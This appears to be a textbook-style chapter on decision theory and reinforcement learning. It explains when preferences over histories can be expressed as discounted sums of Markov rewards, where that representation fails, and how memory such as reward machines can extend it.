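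Preferences are strongly separable if the ranking of any two lists doesn't depend on the entries they share, however many positions differ. Weak separability requires this only for lists that differ in one position. Suppose someone looking for a flat prefers 50 m² in the centre to 40 m² at the beach when both rent for £500, but the reverse when both rent for £400. Her preferences can still be weakly separable, because she may always prefer more space, a lower rent and one of the two locations, other things being equal. They aren't strongly separable, because the rent affects how she trades space against location.

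Debreu proved in 1960 that complete and transitive preferences over lists of three or more relevant items can be written as a sum exactly when they are strongly separable. (If there are uncountably many combinations, the theorem needs a further technical condition.) The sum has the form

*V*₁(*x*₁) + *V*₂(*x*₂) + *V*₃(*x*₃) + …

so each position can have its own scale. To get from here to a discounted sum, we need stationarity, which means that the ranking of two histories stays the same if we put the same event in front of both and move everything else one step later. Stationarity implies that *V*₂, *V*₃ and so on, applied to the delayed items, give the same ranking as *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on gave before the delay. If the set of possible histories is rich enough, two sums that represent the same ranking can differ only in their zero and unit. So each scale is the previous one multiplied by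 a fixed number, apart from a constant, and that number is the discount factor.

According to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), the economist Tjalling Koopmans published the first axioms for discounted sums of this kind in 1960. Most later work, like his, dealt with histories that involve no chance.

Reason doesn't seem to require either separability or stationarity. *Separability* gives the example of someone who wants a glass of wine now and then. She would rather have wine tonight and none for the next two evenings than none on all three. But if we add an evening with wine to the start of both plans, she may prefer the plan with no more wine. Her preferences then violate both conditions, but they don't make her break her plans, whereas hyperbolic discounting can. If she plans on Monday to drink that evening and abstain on Tuesday, she still wants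 to abstain when Tuesday comes, because she remembers drinking on Monday.

The chapter suggests that in such cases the list may leave out something she wants, variety itself, and that we should add an item for it. This restores the sum but makes it less informative, because we could add an item for any pattern we like. In the extreme case, the list would have a single item, the whole history.

### The reward hypothesis

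The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal, the reward. Bowling and colleagues explain why it matters by combining it with the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence.

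Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal and what a payoff may depend on. If a goal is one prescribed action for each situation, the hypothesis is trivially true. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that a designer can assign a payoff of 1 to the prescribed action and −1 to any other. But the designer then has to know the right behaviour before writing down the payoffs, and the payoffs don't show which mistakes are worse than others.

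It is also trivially true if payoffs may depend on the whole past, provided that the agent's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Let *u* be the agent's utility function over histories, and let *h*·*t* be the history *h* followed by the step *t*. The payoff for *t* can then be the change in utility, as it was when we turned the highest payoff into a sum:

*r*(*t*; *h*) = *u*(*h*·*t*) − *u*(*h*)

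In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) use the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to show that for histories of a fixed finite length, payoffs of this kind express exactly the preferences that satisfy the four axioms. So with full memory, the reward hypothesis amounts to the claim that goals obey expected utility theory.

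Payoffs that depend on the whole history can require a lot of memory. If ten things can happen at each step, there are 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps, and each could need its own payoff. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited resources, or an outside observer, might be unable to compute such payoffs. It is more useful to ask which preferences can be expressed with a Markov payoff, which depends only on the current step.

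### A different discount for each step

A standard discounted sum multiplies everything after a step by the same γ, whatever happens in that step. Pitis gives an example where this is too restrictive. A walker follows a cliff forever along a low, middle or high path. She can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Some of her routes have these utilities:

| Route | Utility |
|---|---|
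| Low path forever | 100 |
| Middle path forever | 0 |
| High path forever | 50 |
| From the middle path, jump down at once | 80 |
| From the middle path, walk one step, then jump down | 70 |
| From the high path, jump down twice at once | 70 |
| From the high path, walk one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

Walking one step on the middle path before jumping changes the utility from 80 to 70. With a fixed γ, the payoff for that step must therefore be 70 − 80γ. Likewise, the payoff for a step on the high path must be 60 − 70γ. Each step on the middle path has a payoff 10(1 − γ) higher, so staying on it forever should be better than staying on the high path forever. But the table lists a utility of 0 for staying on the middle path and 50 for staying on the high path.

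The utilities do fit if each kind of step has its own multiplier. If a step on the high path has a payoff of 25 and multiplies the value of the future by 0.5, then staying there forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and walking one step before jumping is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. On the middle path, a payoff of 0 and a multiplier of 0.875 also give the right values.

The walker's utilities are artificial, but the multiplier also has to vary in tasks that end, which are common. It might be 0.9 during the task and 0 at the final step, so that no later payoffs count.

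Pitis derives variable multipliers from seven axioms, including the usual ones for expected utility and a requirement that plans be consistent over time. A multiplier can even be above 1 for some steps, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less. Suppose the walker slips from the high path to the middle path half the time, and a step on the high path has a multiplier of 1.2. If she stays high until she slips and then jumps down, the value *X* of her plan satisfies

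*X* = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5*X* + 0.5 × 80)

so *X* is 182.5. The value is finite because she is practically certain to slip sooner or later.

Pitis proves that for any fixed γ below 1, some set of payoffs makes the truly best policy optimal and gives it the correct value. These payoffs may still rank the other policies wrongly. With γ = 0.9, they correctly lead the walker to jump down at once, but they give a value of −20 to staying on the middle path forever and −30 to staying on the high path forever, when the high path should rank higher. This matters if the agent never finds the best policy, as may happen in a hard task.

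### Preferences that ignore the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive a similar formula by adding just one axiom to the usual four. Their axiom, memorylessness, requires that an agent's ranking of possible futures from a given situation not depend on how it got there. Suppose the agent is about to take a step *t*. By memorylessness, it ranks lotteries over what follows *t* in the same way whether or not we include *t* in the description. Both descriptions therefore have utilities that represent the same preferences over lotteries, and such utilities can differ only in their zero and unit. So there are numbers *r*(*t*) and *m*(*t*), with *m*(*t*) above 0, such that

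*u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + *m*(*t*)*u*(*h*)

for every history *h* that can follow *t*. This takes two numbers for each kind of step, instead of one for each history.

With the multiplier, two better parts can make a worse whole. Suppose a luxurious first week of a holiday has a payoff of 1 but reduces the traveller's enjoyment of the second week to a fifth, while an ordinary first week has a payoff of 0 and leaves the second week unaffected. A luxurious second week has a payoff of 10 and an ordinary one 5. Two luxurious weeks are then worth 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, and two ordinary weeks are worth 5. The traveller prefers luxury in the second week whatever the first was like, so her preferences are memoryless, but simply adding a payoff for each week would not represent them.

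To rule out such cases, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom they call additivity, which forces every multiplier to be 1. It implies that an agent can improve each part of its history separately. A still stronger axiom makes only the start and end states matter, so the utility of a history is the value of its last state minus the value of its first. This suits chess or freestyle swimming, where only the result counts, but not figure skating, which is judged on the performance itself.

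The diner who likes variety violates memorylessness, because she wants B after A and A after B. Her preference can't be written as a sum of payoffs, whatever positive multiplier we use. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding more information about the past to the state, as we did when we recorded her last meal.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues give a condition that covers totals, discounted sums and averages together. It builds on their way of stating that one preference is a certain number of times as strong as another, using only lotteries. Their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, says that putting a step *t* in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by γ(*t*), a number from 0 to 1. In symbols, for any lotteries A and B over histories,

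[1/(1 + γ(*t*))] (*t*·A) + [γ(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(*t*))] (*t*·B) + [γ(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*))] A

where ~ means that the agent is indifferent.

If γ(*t*) is 1, each weight is one half. Suppose a traveller has an even chance of a trip to the mountains or a trip to the sea, with a day's delay before one of them. The axiom then requires her not to mind which trip is delayed, even if she much prefers the sea. An impatient traveller would rather have the delay before the trip she likes less, so her γ(*t*) must be below 1. If it is 0.5, the weights are two thirds and one third. Suppose the sea is worth 10, the mountains 4 and the day's delay 1 by itself. With the delay, the sea trip is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 and the mountain trip 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. A two-thirds chance of the delayed sea trip and a one-third chance of the mountains without delay is worth 4 + 4/3, or about 5.33. A two-thirds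 chance of the delayed mountain trip and a one-third chance of the sea without delay is worth 2 + 10/3, which is the same.

The formula for payoffs follows in a few lines. Take A to be a history *h* and B to be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set the utility of the empty history to 0. Let *r*(*t*) be the utility of the step *t* by itself. Since the agent is indifferent between the two lotteries, they have the same expected utility:

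[1/(1 + γ(*t*))] *u*(*t*·*h*) + 0 = [1/(1 + γ(*t*))] *r*(*t*) + [γ(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*))] *u*(*h*)

Multiplying by 1 + γ(*t*) gives

*u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*)

Applying this repeatedly gives a three-step history the utility *r*(*t*₁) + γ(*t*₁)*r*(*t*₂) + γ(*t*₁)γ(*t*₂)*r*(*t*₃). Conversely, any preference represented this way satisfies all five axioms. So the axioms hold for exactly the preferences over histories that Markov payoffs and multipliers of this kind can express.

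The agent's preferences also determine γ(*t*). If a step is worth 4 when it happens once and 6 when it happens twice in a row, the second occurrence adds 2, half as much as the first, so γ(*t*) is 0.5. Bowling and colleagues describe an efficient procedure that finds the payoffs and multipliers from comparisons of short histories like these.

Pitis objects to starting from preferences over finished histories. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and gets home safely may have the same history as one who knew the bend was clear, yet we may judge the two drives differently because of what could have happened. Pitis therefore ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy, whose outcomes are still uncertain. Pitis admits that people rarely face such choices, since an agent only chooses between policies from its current state. This makes the preferences hard to measure.

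The memory used to determine a payoff can belong to someone other than the agent. In a second version of their theorem, Bowling and colleagues let a designer observe more than the agent does and send it payoffs based on those observations. A cook could learn from such payoffs to vary the meals of a customer who remembers what she has eaten. But if the cook forgets the last meal and has no record of it, he can't tell which dish will please her next, and choosing at random may be the best he can do.

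### Goals that Markov payoffs can't express

Abel and colleagues allowed a task to be a set of acceptable policies, and found some sets that no Markov payoff can pick out. Bowling and colleagues discuss an example with two rooms and the same two actions in each, where a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two rooms.

Suppose payoffs made both acceptable policies better than the other two. If the acceptable policies are equally good, either action is best in either room, so taking the same action in both rooms is just as good. If one is worse, the agent can improve it by changing its action in a single room, which makes an unacceptable policy better than an acceptable one. The right action in one room depends on the action in the other, as with the diner's second meal. The same repair works, and Abel and colleagues later showed how to add the missing information to the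 state.

In their other example, an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in what they would do in a state that neither ever reaches. They produce the same histories and so earn the same payoffs. Bowling and colleagues rule out such goals by assumption. That seems reasonable, because a designer who cares what a robot would do in a fire presumably thinks a fire might happen, and can then include it among the possible outcomes.

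In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate also found that Markov payoffs can't express most tasks with several objectives, most tasks that involve attitudes to risk, or most of what they call modal tasks.

Several objectives can be combined into one payoff if they trade off at a fixed rate. For example, a designer of self-driving taxis could decide that a minute saved is always worth a certain amount of energy. But suppose she wants to maximize the lower of the taxi's two average scores, one for punctuality and one for saving energy. A plan that scores 4 and 0 and a plan that scores 0 and 4 both have a lower score of 0. Tossing a coin to choose between them averages 2 on each, so she prefers the toss to either plan. No expected sum of payoffs can rank the toss above both plans, as with the forager that had to limit its risk of death.

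Bowling and colleagues describe a risk-averse agent that wants a high average total but loses points for variance. It first receives 0 or 1 with equal chance, then chooses between 0 and 1. Suppose its score is the average total minus three times the variance. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. If it chooses the opposite of the first payoff, its total is always 1, so it scores 1. The best choice therefore depends on the first payoff, as it can for an agent that ranks outcomes by their highest payoff.

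Bowling and colleagues attribute this to the fifth axiom and propose adding the first payoff to the state. This is enough to make the best policy optimal, but it doesn't recover the agent's whole ranking, because the variance penalty also violates independence, which no amount of memory can fix. The agent prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0, but it scores an even chance of the two at 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so it prefers the certain 0 to the gamble.

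Modal tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is a robot exploring a building while always being able to get back to the entrance. Stepping through a certain door may be harmless in one building, but in another the door locks behind the robot. The step looks the same in both, so a payoff that depends only on the step can't be right for both. If the designer knows the building, she can subtract points for using doors that lock, but she has to work out in advance which steps can be undone, and do it again for each new building.

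### Combining goals with different discount factors

Even if each of an agent's goals fits a Markov payoff, their combination may not. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes a person who can either work or play each day. A day of play pays 0.5, and she discounts play by γ = 0.5. A day of work pays 0.3, and she discounts work by γ = 0.9, since its benefits come later anyway. She adds the two values together:

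| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But the next day she faces the same table, so she plays and puts off work again. She ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

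Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose the combined preference satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and ranks two options as equal whenever they are equally good for every separate goal. By a theorem of John Harsanyi, its utility is then a weighted sum of the goals' utilities. Suppose also that the agent's plans are consistent over time. Some pairs of plans are equally good for work but not for play. Only play matters in comparing them, so the combined preference must discount as play does. Other pairs differ only in work, so it must also discount as work does. The two discount factors must therefore be the same.

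The fix is to let the goals' weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's own discount factor. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so she starts work as planned. The agent has to store only one extra number for each goal instead of a full history.

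However, the first day's weights now determine everything that follows. After ten days, the weight of play relative to work is less than 0.3% of its original value. This may be acceptable for one person with a deadline, but an agent that serves several generations would keep following the first generation's wishes. Pitis proposes a compromise in which the influence of earlier weights gradually fades.

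In one test, the person's taste changes over the first ten days, until she values only an occasional day of play. If the original weights never fade, she plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 to her on the first day. If each day's weights are 90% inherited and 10% new, she plays for a day, works for 14, and then plays every tenth day. This is worth 3.105 by her original standard, so she gives up little, though her later choices no longer follow the original plan exactly. If nothing is inherited, the value falls to 2.635.

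### Keeping less of the past

With a full record of the past, payoffs can express any of the missing preferences that satisfy the usual four axioms, but keeping such a record is rarely practical. One alternative is a reward machine, which has a finite set of internal states that change with the history and determine the current payoff. For the diner, the machine needs one state for each possible last meal. Another alternative is linear temporal logic, which describes a goal with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It can be used to specify that a robot must always eventually return to its charging station, the endless goal whose score was hard to divide into payoffs.

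*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying goals by which rankings of policies each can produce. Reward machines, linear temporal logic and long-run averages can each express some task the other two can't. A few of the 17 can express everything the others can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect none of these is practical to optimise in general.

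Agents at that end of the range maximise a utility function over whole histories and have no payoffs. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI, an idealised agent designed to learn in almost any environment, to utility functions of this kind. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the far future can make only a small difference to utility. If the agent thinks its history might break off, it may also need a utility for every unfinished history, whereas an agent that adds up payoffs can use the total it has received by then.

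An agent can also plan step by step without a sum of payoffs. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe an agent for which some event is an unacceptable risk. It ranks safe policies by expected utility, but once there is any chance of the event, it considers only the size of that chance. This ranking violates continuity. It also violates independence, because two safe lotteries of different value become equally good when we mix the same chance of the event into both. No payoffs can express this goal, even with full memory. The agent still has a best policy, because replacing a later part of its plan with something at least as good never makes the whole plan worse. When some risk is unavoidable, however, the agent doesn't care how well it does otherwise.

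*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) shows how to derive the smallest sufficient memory from the preferences. It merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, every possible plan from there on has the same value after either one, and they remain equivalent whatever happens next. Suppose a person gets used to whatever she consumes. Her habit level starts at 0, and after each period it becomes the average of its old value and the amount she just consumed. If she consumes 4 and then 2, or nothing and then 4, her habit level ends at 2. If past consumption affects her preferences only through this habit, we can merge the two histories and store only her habit level.

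Haskell proves that no smaller addition to the physical state can support a step-by-step evaluation of the same preferences. In this evaluation, one function combines the possible values of the future into a single number, and a second combines that number with current consumption. Expected discounted payoff, which is a sum, is the special case in which the first function takes the average and the second multiplies it by γ and adds the current payoff. The theory covers only histories of a fixed finite length, and its axioms still require complete preferences and consistent plans. If every difference in the past matters to the agent, no histories can be merged, and the smallest sufficient memory is the whole history.
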